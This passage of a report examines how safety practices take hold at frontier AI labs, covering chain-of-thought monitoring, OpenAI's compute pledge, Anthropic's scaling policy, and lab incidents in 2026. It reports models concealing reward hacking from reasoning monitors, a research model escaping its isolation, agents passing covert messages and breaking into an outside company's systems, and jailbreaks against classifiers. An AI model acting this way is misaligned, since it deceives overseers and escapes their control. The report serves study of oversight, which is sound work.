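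Persuading technology companies to act on ethical concerns has been harder than this advice suggests. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. They called them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they were trying to establish new practices inside their organisations. Their employers had public ethics principles, but product development often had little to do with those principles.

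Three obstacles came up repeatedly. Companies organised work around product launches, which made ethics hard to prioritise. They rewarded staff for improving metrics, and ethics is hard to measure. They also reorganised teams so often that people lost the relationships and knowledge they depended on.

As a result, individuals took on considerable personal risk when they raised a problem, particularly if they came from marginalised backgrounds. When a company doesn't require a review before every launch, an employee who raises a problem looks like the person holding everybody up, rather than a reviewer doing a routine job.

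The study did not cover frontier-lab safety teams, and 25 interviews can't show how often people suffer for speaking up. Safety researchers at the labs are also scarce and well paid, which gives many of them some protection. But frontier labs have all three obstacles too, and an engineer outside the safety team has no mandate to do safety work. Bringing finished code may reduce the risk, because a manager can reject a pull request without anyone having made an accusation. An employee who thinks a launch should stop can't make that request seem as harmless.

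### Did a paper protect models' written reasoning?

Reasoning models write out their working, which researchers call the chain of thought, before they answer. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that one pass through the network can do only part of the work on a hard problem, so the model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in.

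In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that developers should make use of it. A second AI system can read the chain of thought and flag suspicious plans. Models that exploit flaws in their tests often say so openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". There are two reasons why this might keep working:

- Necessity: inside a transformer, information flows from earlier layers to later ones, and it can get back to the earlier layers only through text the model has written. Long chains of reasoning therefore have to pass through the text.
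- Propensity: models tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. This is less reliable, because a model could stop doing it.

Neither guarantees that the text is complete or honest. Korbak and colleagues also warned that monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour this way, might be fragile. Training that rewards only correct answers could make the reasoning drift from readable English. Rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself could teach a model to write what its developers like to see. New architectures could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out.

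"Chain of Thought Monitorability" asked developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany a release), and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. It proposed no bans. It said that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in alignment, and that a firm commitment to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could rule out better methods.

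The paper was very well constructed as issue selling. Its two lead authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but 22 of the 41 authors were at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; its chief research officer, Mark Chen; and a founder of DeepMind, Shane Legg. *Concrete Problems* also had allies from several institutions in 2016, but this paper's included people who could change what their labs did. All of them signed as individuals, so no lab had to approve a policy first.

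The proposal also did well on Nanda's four tests. A monitor that reads text sits outside the model, and a lab doesn't need to build anything to avoid penalising the reasoning.

Labs and researchers have since done much of the work recommended in the paper. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), which cites the paper as a motive, proposed easy-to-run measures of whether the reasoning is readable and whether it covers what matters. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test of whether models can deliberately shape their written reasoning, which is close to a question raised in the earlier paper. Most models couldn't do this well. This is reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning when asked will probably struggle to hide a plan there.

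Such tests can reveal things developers would otherwise miss. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any other current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (October 2026) explained that Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, as Cheng quotes it, describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that did put direct pressure on the reasoning. In that run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise means 126 hacks for every 100 before, unmentioned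 hacks rose from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

Anca Dragan was an author of both the July 2025 paper and Google's policy announcement. This suggests a link between the two, but it also makes the paper's effect harder to judge, because Dragan may already have held this view. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had reported similar experiments in March 2025. With light training against a monitor, models became more capable and better aligned, but with more pressure they learned to hide their intentions. Five of its nine authors later signed the July paper. The commentary *The Most Forbidden Technique* turned the result into a rule that developers should never train on the reasoning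 they use to catch misbehaviour. Google's policy is closer to that rule than to the July paper, which allowed for exceptions.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice includes the reporting the paper asked for, as a filing to the EU's AI Office. But the code probably owes little to the paper, since both came out in the same month. The paper's most plausible effect was to give several labs a shared name for the problem, a list of tests to build, and a public standard that critics could hold them to.

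Critics applied that standard to OpenAI in September 2026, when The Information reported that the company had built its Astra model partly with "recurrent depth", a method that passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly. The method makes a model cheaper to run but lets it do more reasoning without writing it down. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler wrote that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who had also signed the 2025 paper, said it might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

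Pachocki replied that OpenAI had worked to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring since its first reasoning models, and he promised to share more details of the architecture later. Other researchers there said that OpenAI had limited the method so that Astra's reasoning stayed readable. The paper Pachocki signed only suggested that developers consider whether to adopt such an architecture and document the decision if they released the model, so using the method did not by itself go against its recommendations. Several critics were less worried about Astra than about other labs copying the method and taking it further.

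Astra also shows how much easier it is to adopt a safety practice that requires little effort or compute. Leaving the reasoning alone during training takes no engineering, whereas giving up recurrent depth entirely would have meant using much more compute on every answer. OpenAI adopted a new architecture even though, by Nanda's tests, that should be about the hardest change to get into a model. Saving compute gives many teams a reason to put up with the disruption, and few safety techniques have a similar benefit.

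Even a lab that avoids such architectures may gradually lose chain-of-thought monitoring as a safeguard. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models with better pretraining, measured by how well they predict text, could do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could also increase models' control over what they wrote. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, although OpenAI relies on monitorability in its safety cases. In December 2025, Shah's median estimate was that chain-of-thought monitoring would last another four or five years. A year later, draganover (2026) wrote in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that OpenAI and Anthropic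 were discussing how to move beyond it. draganover called on every frontier lab to publish how much reasoning its models can do without writing it down, as OpenAI already had.

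## What do plans and commitments from the top achieve?

A researcher who wants a safety technique in a released model usually has to persuade one busy team after another. Executives could in principle make this unnecessary by reserving compute, funding a team and telling every department to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic both made large public commitments to safety in 2023. OpenAI promised compute for one research problem, and Anthropic promised that certain safeguards would be ready before its models became dangerous enough to need them.

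### OpenAI's promise of compute

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving within four years the core technical problems of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intentions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on people judging what a model does, and people can't reliably judge a system that understands far more than they do.

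The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use a vast amount of compute to put it to work on the problem. Getting there would take three kinds of research:

1. Training: AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge.
2. Checking: automated searches would look for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
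3. Stress-testing: researchers would train misaligned models on purpose and see whether their methods caught them.

This plan needed a lot of compute, unlike much safety research. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years. Leike tweeted that this was "not a small amount", and most of the company's earlier alignment team joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

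Few safety projects have had clearer official support, but OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, days after both its leaders left, and reassigned the remaining members. Kahn (2024) interviewed about six people familiar with the team's work for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, and all of them said the team had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets. The sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions.

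The team still published some research, including experiments from December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One source said the shortage of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares, so outsiders can't check their accounts. They also disagreed about timing. Five said the problems got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had faced them from the start. But they agreed that the team was short of compute, and Leike wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

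OpenAI, McGrew and Murati didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did reply publicly to Leike, thanking him and saying the company had to keep "elevating" its safety work as the stakes rose. They also described an approach that relied much more on testing models under development than on working out in theory how to make future ones safe. This may explain why OpenAI's leaders no longer favoured the team's research, but it doesn't explain what had happened to the compute.

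### What did 20% mean?

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never settled how to calculate the 20%. The team didn't know whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and then most of the total in the fourth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the compute OpenAI had secured came to 1,000 units a year. The team could then have expected any of these amounts:

| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
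|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 5% every year | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Mostly in the last year | 10 | 10 | 10 | 170 |

A team that received 10 units in its first year would be exactly on schedule by one interpretation and 190 units short by another.

The pledge also covered only compute "secured to date", so its size was fixed while OpenAI's supply of compute was growing. If the supply doubled every year, from 1,000 units in the first year to 8,000 in the fourth, OpenAI would have 15,000 units over the four years. A pledge of 200 units would be 1.3% of that total, and even 800 units would be 5.3%.

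OpenAI also didn't promise all this compute to the Superalignment team. It dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute, so research elsewhere in the company could have counted. The team's shortage therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its word, particularly since the company disbanded the team with more than three years of the period left. But the pledge was of little use in an argument about next quarter's chips because nobody could measure it, and Leike couldn't show McGrew that the team was owed a particular number of chips by a particular date.

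Intel's planners moved factory capacity to microprocessors before executives changed the official strategy. OpenAI did nearly the opposite. It announced a new strategy but kept allocating compute through the same quarterly process, in which every other team was also asking for more, so what Burgelman calls the structural context hadn't changed. If management never budgets for what it promises, induced work can run out of resources as easily as an employee's evening project.

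OpenAI has since handled compute for one safety task differently. The compute for monitoring its models grows automatically with their use, so no safety researcher has to ask for it each quarter. When OpenAI expanded this monitoring in 2026, it required extra compute equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Inference means running a trained model, so a job that takes 1,000 chip-hours needs about 200 more for the monitor. The company hasn't disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors, so this figure can't be compared with the 2023 pledge.

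### Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to safeguards instead of a budget. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea and later joined the company, assessed the results in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in February 2026. He considers protection against jailbreaks a partial success. Anthropic focused this protection on a few dangerous uses, especially by novices seeking help to make chemical or biological weapons. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something very much like the RSP.

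The main technical defence is a system called Constitutional Classifiers. Researchers write down which kinds of content are allowed and forbidden, use a model to generate many examples of each, and train separate programs on those examples to screen requests and answers. Karnofsky says that researchers prioritised this work largely because of pressure from the RSP.

In early 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in a test with 10,000 artificially generated attempts. The classifiers also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a public challenge that February, four people got past them on all eight forbidden questions. A second version, which Anthropic described in January 2026, added only about 1% to the running cost.

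A good classifier was only part of what Anthropic needed. Karnofsky lists other jobs, which belonged to people with different managers and priorities:

- building the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, and updating those systems as the classifiers changed
- keeping the service fast and cheap without weakening the protection
- dealing with customers whose harmless requests it blocked
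- deciding which customers should be exempt
- making sure that other companies offering Anthropic's models ran the same classifiers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer took part in many of these decisions and met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky thinks that otherwise some people would have made jailbreaks a priority and others wouldn't, and protection would have been weak. If five departments each had an independent 80% chance of doing their part, all five would do it only 33% of the time. Raising each department's chance to 97% would raise the combined chance to 86%. A researcher with an excellent classifier could have persuaded one or two of these departments, but probably not all of them, and would have had to persuade them again each time the classifier changed.

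Having to explain decisions in public also influenced staff. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it published a report on why it thought they were good enough. Karnofsky has since heard colleagues object to loosening the classifiers because they would have to justify the change in the next update. Managers can still decide to weaken the protection, but they have to disclose it.

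One critic, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doubts that this should count as a success. The critic thinks someone can jailbreak almost any model with about ten hours of effort, far less time than it takes to build a biological weapon, but had spent only about five hours on the question and admitted the view might be wrong. Anthropic's tests don't fully answer the objection, because most of the 10,000 attempts could fail while a patient expert still succeeds. The classifiers are probably more useful against people who lack skill or give up easily, such as the novices in Karnofsky's example.

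He is also "pretty uncertain" whether the result was worth the effort. Without the RSP, researchers might have found something better to do, though he likes that the project was fairly quick and produced something the company could use. So there is better evidence that the RSP changed Anthropic's priorities than that it improved them.

### More security, but perhaps the wrong kind

Karnofsky's verdict on information security is mixed. The RSP led Anthropic to make a concerted effort across the company, add security staff and systems, and focus on stopping thieves from copying model weights. Much of the effort went into limiting how fast data can leave Anthropic's network. For example, copying out one terabyte of model weights at a limit of one megabyte a second would take more than 11 days, giving the security team time to notice.

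He thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic underinvested in "unsexy" security work, the many small improvements that would help against many kinds of attack, not only the theft of weights. Researchers left to themselves tend to avoid dull work, and here a plan from the top seems to have led to similar neglect. Once a company has named one danger in a public policy, work on other dangers has to compete for the same engineers.

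Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some believed Anthropic had to stop even a technically skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover sophisticated insiders, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met that version even without the new limits. Two engineers could therefore both have been working towards "ASL-3 security" with quite different goals. OpenAI's researchers had a similar problem with the meaning of 20%.

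### Goals that nobody could meet

Karnofsky is most critical of how the RSP affected preparation for the levels after ASL-3. Most people at Anthropic understood these levels to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing AI development, possibly for years, or restricting the use of models enough to have a similar effect.

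The urgency that had helped with ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could try approaches that would probably fail and waste a lot of money and effort, or they could improve security gradually and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

The RSP also made it harder to assess risk honestly. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he isn't an ideal judge because he was under that pressure himself.

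The evidence was often inconclusive, so this pressure could matter. Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. When the data are consistent with either conclusion, a severe penalty for reaching one of them is likely to influence which people choose.

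Karnofsky concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious, achievable and very likely to be beneficial. He says a runner gets a faster time by aiming for a personal best than for a world record. His judgements of the RSP's goals fit this pattern:

| Goal | Ambitious? | Achievable? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist jailbreaks for a few dangerous uses | Yes | Yes, as it turned out | Departments cooperated and protection improved |
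| ASL-3 security, excluding sophisticated insiders | Not very | Yes | Anthropic probably met it without the new limits |
| ASL-3 security, including sophisticated insiders | Yes | Not in the time available | Staff were confused about the aim |
| Protection against state-backed attackers | Yes | Not without a very long delay | Urgency faded and risk assessment suffered |

The policy's goals were based on what would make the risk low, not on what the company could do. Karnofsky had assumed that companies would reject impossible goals because they knew more about what was achievable, but they didn't, at least not soon enough. The critic of the jailbreak work claims to have told Anthropic employees repeatedly that security against states was unachievable, and says that they dismissed the warning and deferred to the company's security chief. Whether or not that account is fair, someone who worked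 on security at Anthropic every day could presumably have raised the same doubt. Leaders need to give such people a way to correct a plan before it becomes a public promise.

### What version 3 replaced

Karnofsky started pushing for a new policy in February 2025 and led the work on it. The old RSP had combined three jobs that version 3 separates:

- Recommendations for the industry describe what it would take to keep AI safe everywhere. Anthropic no longer presents them as its own plan.
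- Risk Reports describe the current risk from all of Anthropic's models, including those that only its staff use.
- The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for Anthropic's own safety work.

For each goal on the Roadmap, Anthropic asked who would have to be involved and whether those people thought they could achieve it. It also asked when it might regret the commitment because the effort would have reduced risk more elsewhere. The goals can change, but the company says it will try not to weaken them just because it failed to meet them. It no longer promises to delay development or release for as long as it takes to meet them.

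One objection is that a lab can ignore a goal if missing it has no consequences. Karnofsky replies that the old policy never made people sacrifice everything else either. He thinks it mostly worked because everyone knew the company had declared a goal and its leaders supported it, so anyone who got in the way could expect an argument with their superiors. Missing a goal under the Roadmap should still embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews.

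That is plausible, but the evidence comes from the old policy. Departments cooperated on jailbreaks while Anthropic was still saying it might have to stop training or releasing models. Nobody can tell from that case how much they would have done if embarrassment were the only consequence of missing the goal. Karnofsky isn't confident that the Roadmap will work as well as he hopes.

Other critics were angrier about trust. One says Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, and regards the change as a broken promise. Another wrote that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to drop the commitment to pause, and that some had made career decisions because of that commitment. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding commitment, though the policy had always allowed for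 revision. In the discussion that followed, he said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, and that other major projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition.

The dispute matters for whether the Roadmap can succeed. If its influence depends on employees believing that their leaders mean what they publish, reversing one public commitment makes the next one less persuasive. Keeping a commitment that everyone knows the company will abandon is not much better, and Karnofsky argues that honestly revising the policy now does less harm than scrapping it when it becomes inconvenient. He doesn't believe any frontier lab would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and he thinks some competitors would treat another lab's pause as an opportunity.

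Critics also worried that companies could publish empty Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Karnofsky admits that nothing in the policy forces these documents to be good. He hopes outsiders will compare what companies publish and put pressure on those that do it badly. Review by independent experts would help, but Anthropic has committed to it only at a very high level of capability. Karnofsky says the company has little experience with such reviews and that impartial reviewers are hard to find, partly because Anthropic's staff could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the job. At the time, an outside review of the company's first Risk Report under the new policy was under way.

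Version 3 of Anthropic's policy was easier to revise than its predecessor. Replacing the old policy took a year, but Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, less than five months after version 3 launched. Faster revision could help the company drop bad goals sooner, but it also gives outsiders more changes to check.

### Managed crises

Another reason to value safety frameworks, according to Neel Nanda, is that they create "managed crises". When tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, or staff can't rule that out, the lab suddenly needs a safeguard, so a technique that somebody has already prepared gets used. For example, researchers had published their results on Constitutional Classifiers a few months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, so the company didn't have to start from nothing when it needed the protection.

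Thresholds make plans more useful to employees with ideas of their own. An engineer with an evening project can use a threshold to estimate when her colleagues will need her work and have it ready, instead of having to persuade them that a future danger deserves their time now. The strategy doesn't have to include her project in advance, as long as the project solves a problem the lab has promised to solve. But if the framework leaves out the danger she is working on, no test result will create a deadline for her project.

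OpenAI had an unmanaged crisis in July 2026, when one of its research models escaped the controls meant to keep it off the internet. During an internal cybersecurity test, the model wrote files to a service that OpenAI used to import software packages, and agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used the files to exchange messages. The agents also reached the internet through this service and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

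In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest planned release for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources towards safety.

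OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the break-in and to early signs that Astra might reach the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had defined that threshold before anyone knew which model might reach it, so this part of the crisis was managed. The break-in and the early signs came within weeks of each other, so it is impossible to tell whether the threshold alone would have led to a pause.

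### What OpenAI now requires

OpenAI (2026) published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. It divides a model's life into three stages and relies on different protections in each, as 日本時事新聞 describes:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in their ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
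| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse |

At OpenAI, a model can't move to the next stage until it and its safeguards pass a safety review. If the evidence isn't good enough, the company can stop training or withhold the release. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and the board's safety committee oversees them.

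The research stage has changed the most. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from 2025, required safeguards before OpenAI deployed a model with high-risk capabilities, but required them during development only for models at the critical level. The main model in the July break-in was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a pre-release review would not have covered it. OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access and monitors all their inference. It also uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways to escape the isolation.

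Some of the new protections were not yet in place when the next problem occurred. On 20 September, an agent working on a training task found a badly configured part of the network and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. A central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

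Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI also held back a finished model that September, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns the company's researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against its unauthorised behaviour. The company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

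The Astra delay seems to have needed both the researchers who noticed the problem and spoke up and the company standard that leaders could use to judge their concerns. Outside pressure may have contributed too, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement and Altman had joined calls for the industry to slow down. Still, the delay is one of the clearest cases of a frontier lab giving up a planned launch date because of how a model behaved.

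### What a required review adds

Volunteers could have done some of this work. Any researcher can test a model for unauthorised behaviour, and a good one may find problems that a standard review would miss. But volunteers can't guarantee that somebody tests every model. If they had a 90% chance of checking each release, they would have only a 35% chance of checking all of the next ten. They might well miss the rushed releases, because that is when people have the least spare time.

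A required review also means that when nobody is sure about a launch, the team that wants it has to produce the evidence. Without a review, the launch goes ahead unless someone makes a strong enough case against it, and the employees who worked on AI ethics at other technology companies found how risky objecting can be. In September 2026 OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It would like this to become a full safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but treats that as a future aim.

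Some protections also need authority over systems that many teams share. OpenAI's emergency stop works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to put a stopping function in their own program. An employee could invent and prototype such a system, but only management can require everyone's work to run through it. Cutting off internet access, which must have slowed some colleagues' research, also needed management's authority.

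Compulsory reviews are weaker against dangers that nobody has thought of, as the July break-in showed. They also depend on the people at the top. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. A leader who refused Superalignment's requests for compute in 2023 could also have rejected a review's recommendation. The main difference is that the leader would now be rejecting a specific written finding, and directors could ask why.

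Karnofsky warns that safety-minded employees often do much of the work that a policy creates, and that compliance can take them away from what should be their top priorities. Suppose a safety team of ten spends 60% of its time on required tests and reports. If new rules raise that to 80%, the time left for the team's own ideas falls by half, from the equivalent of four people to two. The rules could still be worthwhile, but a lab that adds reviews without adding staff loses some research that nobody has planned yet. Karnofsky also fears that people who find a requirement unreasonable will follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

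OpenAI's rules for disclosing incidents are meant to combine employees' judgement with a formal process. Any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group decides when people disagree, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI also says it searches for incidents itself, so that publication doesn't depend on someone coming forward. An engineer who notices a failure that no reviewer was looking for can therefore raise it without first finding a sympathetic executive, although senior staff still have the final say.

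## What happens when a project's backers leave or lose support?

OpenAI's emergency stop would probably keep working for a while even if every engineer who built it resigned. Most safety projects are more fragile, because they need a researcher who understands the work and a manager who keeps approving it. If each of them has a 25% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that both are still there after four years is about 10%.

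### Leaving to start another lab

Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei rejected the common explanations that he left because he opposed OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or opposed selling AI products. He had helped commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was about how to do such things carefully and honestly, and that it was more productive to leave with people he trusted than to keep arguing against someone else's vision.

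The New Yorker's story about the disputed Microsoft contract makes the split sound more personal. Both accounts can be true, since anyone who doubts a chief executive's word will also doubt promises about how careful the company will be. OpenAI's friendly announcement in December 2020 said the group's new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. That describes Anthropic's first two years better than it describes the company today.

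Anthropic's founders took their skills and research questions with them, but OpenAI kept the models, the code and the supercomputer. Its staff later used RLHF on GPT-3 and then in ChatGPT, although several of the people who had developed the method had left. Chris Olah continued his interpretability research at Anthropic, while two of his former teammates stayed at OpenAI and co-wrote a 2023 paper that used GPT-4 to explain what parts of GPT-2 do. The split left two competing labs working on much the same problems.

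Few people who leave a lab could start their own as Anthropic's founders did. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round, largely because investors already knew what its founders had built. An engineer who leaves with a good idea for a safety test loses access to the unreleased models she wanted to test, and usually has to leave her code behind.

Other people leave mainly to warn the public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders also agreed and said he would soon introduce a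 bill to pause AI development. The posts got far more attention than most safety research does, but nothing in the report suggests that either lab changed a project because of them.

### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, left OpenAI in May 2024, the day after it released GPT-4o. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI*, Leike complained not only about the shortage of compute but also that the company had lost its way on safety and that its culture had become increasingly hostile to safety work. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

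Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune (2024) in August that nearly half of the staff who once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had gone. He estimated that the group had shrunk from about 30 people to 16, and thought they had given up individually rather than acting together. This is one critic's estimate of a small group whose boundaries are unclear. By October, Fortune was describing the departures as around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff", a much broader category. Kokotajlo's estimate does not show that half of everyone working on misuse, testing and product safety had left.

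The departures ended some teams, but the work often carried on somewhere else:

| Team or project | What happened to it | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Disbanded in May 2024 | Some members joined other OpenAI teams, and Leike took up the same research questions at Anthropic |
| AGI Readiness | Disbanded in October 2024 | Economic research went to OpenAI's chief economist, and other projects to several teams, including Mission Alignment |
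| Mission Alignment | Disbanded in February 2026 | OpenAI moved the members to other teams and made their leader "chief futurist" |
| Preparedness | Lost two heads by spring 2025, and its status has been in dispute since July 2026 | Testing continues under OpenAI's written framework |
| Text watermarking | OpenAI had not released it when Scott Aaronson left in 2024 | Google put a watermark of its own into Gemini |

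At Anthropic, Leike's new team worked on supervising models more capable than their supervisors and on automating alignment research. Both had been central to Superalignment. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over some of its alignment work, followed him to Anthropic in August. Sutskever started his own company. Superalignment's ideas therefore survived quite well for the field as a whole, but OpenAI's plan to spend a large amount of compute on them over four years did not, and the researchers who left couldn't take that compute with them.

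OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for more powerful AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, wanted to work on these questions from outside the industry, and OpenAI broke up the team when he left. Some of its projects went to Mission Alignment, a team that was only about a month old. When OpenAI closed that team 16 months later, any remaining work on those projects needed a third team in a year and a half. The people all had other jobs to go to, but after each move a new manager could decide that other work was more urgent.

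### A working tool that nobody had to use

A project can be technically finished and still go unused, as happened with watermarking at OpenAI. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, joined the company in 2022 for two years and developed a way to mark text so that a program could later recognise it as ChatGPT's.

A language model assigns a probability p to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Normally the software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme uses a secret key and the preceding text to give each token a number r between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. The software picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p). If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and their numbers are 0.9 and 0.4, their scores are 0.81 and 0.16, so the software picks the first. Across many choices, each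 token still appears as often as it would under normal random selection, so a reader notices nothing. But the chosen tokens tend to have high numbers, averaging about 0.67 in this two-token case, compared with 0.5 in text written without the key. Over a few hundred words, a detector can spot the difference.

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had a working watermarking tool and had argued about releasing it for about two years. OpenAI had reasonable grounds to hesitate. In a company survey, nearly a third of loyal ChatGPT users said a watermark would put them off if rivals didn't have one, and paraphrasing can remove the mark. In *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson is fairly cheerful, writing that after a long delay, interest in watermarking had risen at OpenAI, at other companies and among legislators. But interest is much weaker than a requirement, and no launch had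 to wait for the watermark.

### When safety becomes everyone's responsibility

In June 2024, Casey Newton described a pattern behind such closures in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* A technology company sets up an idealistic team and prioritizes its work for a while. Then executives lose enthusiasm, commercial pressures return, and funding shrinks. Some employees speak out, and the company dissolves the team, saying its work is now everyone's responsibility. Newton's earlier examples were Meta and Google's AI ethics team.

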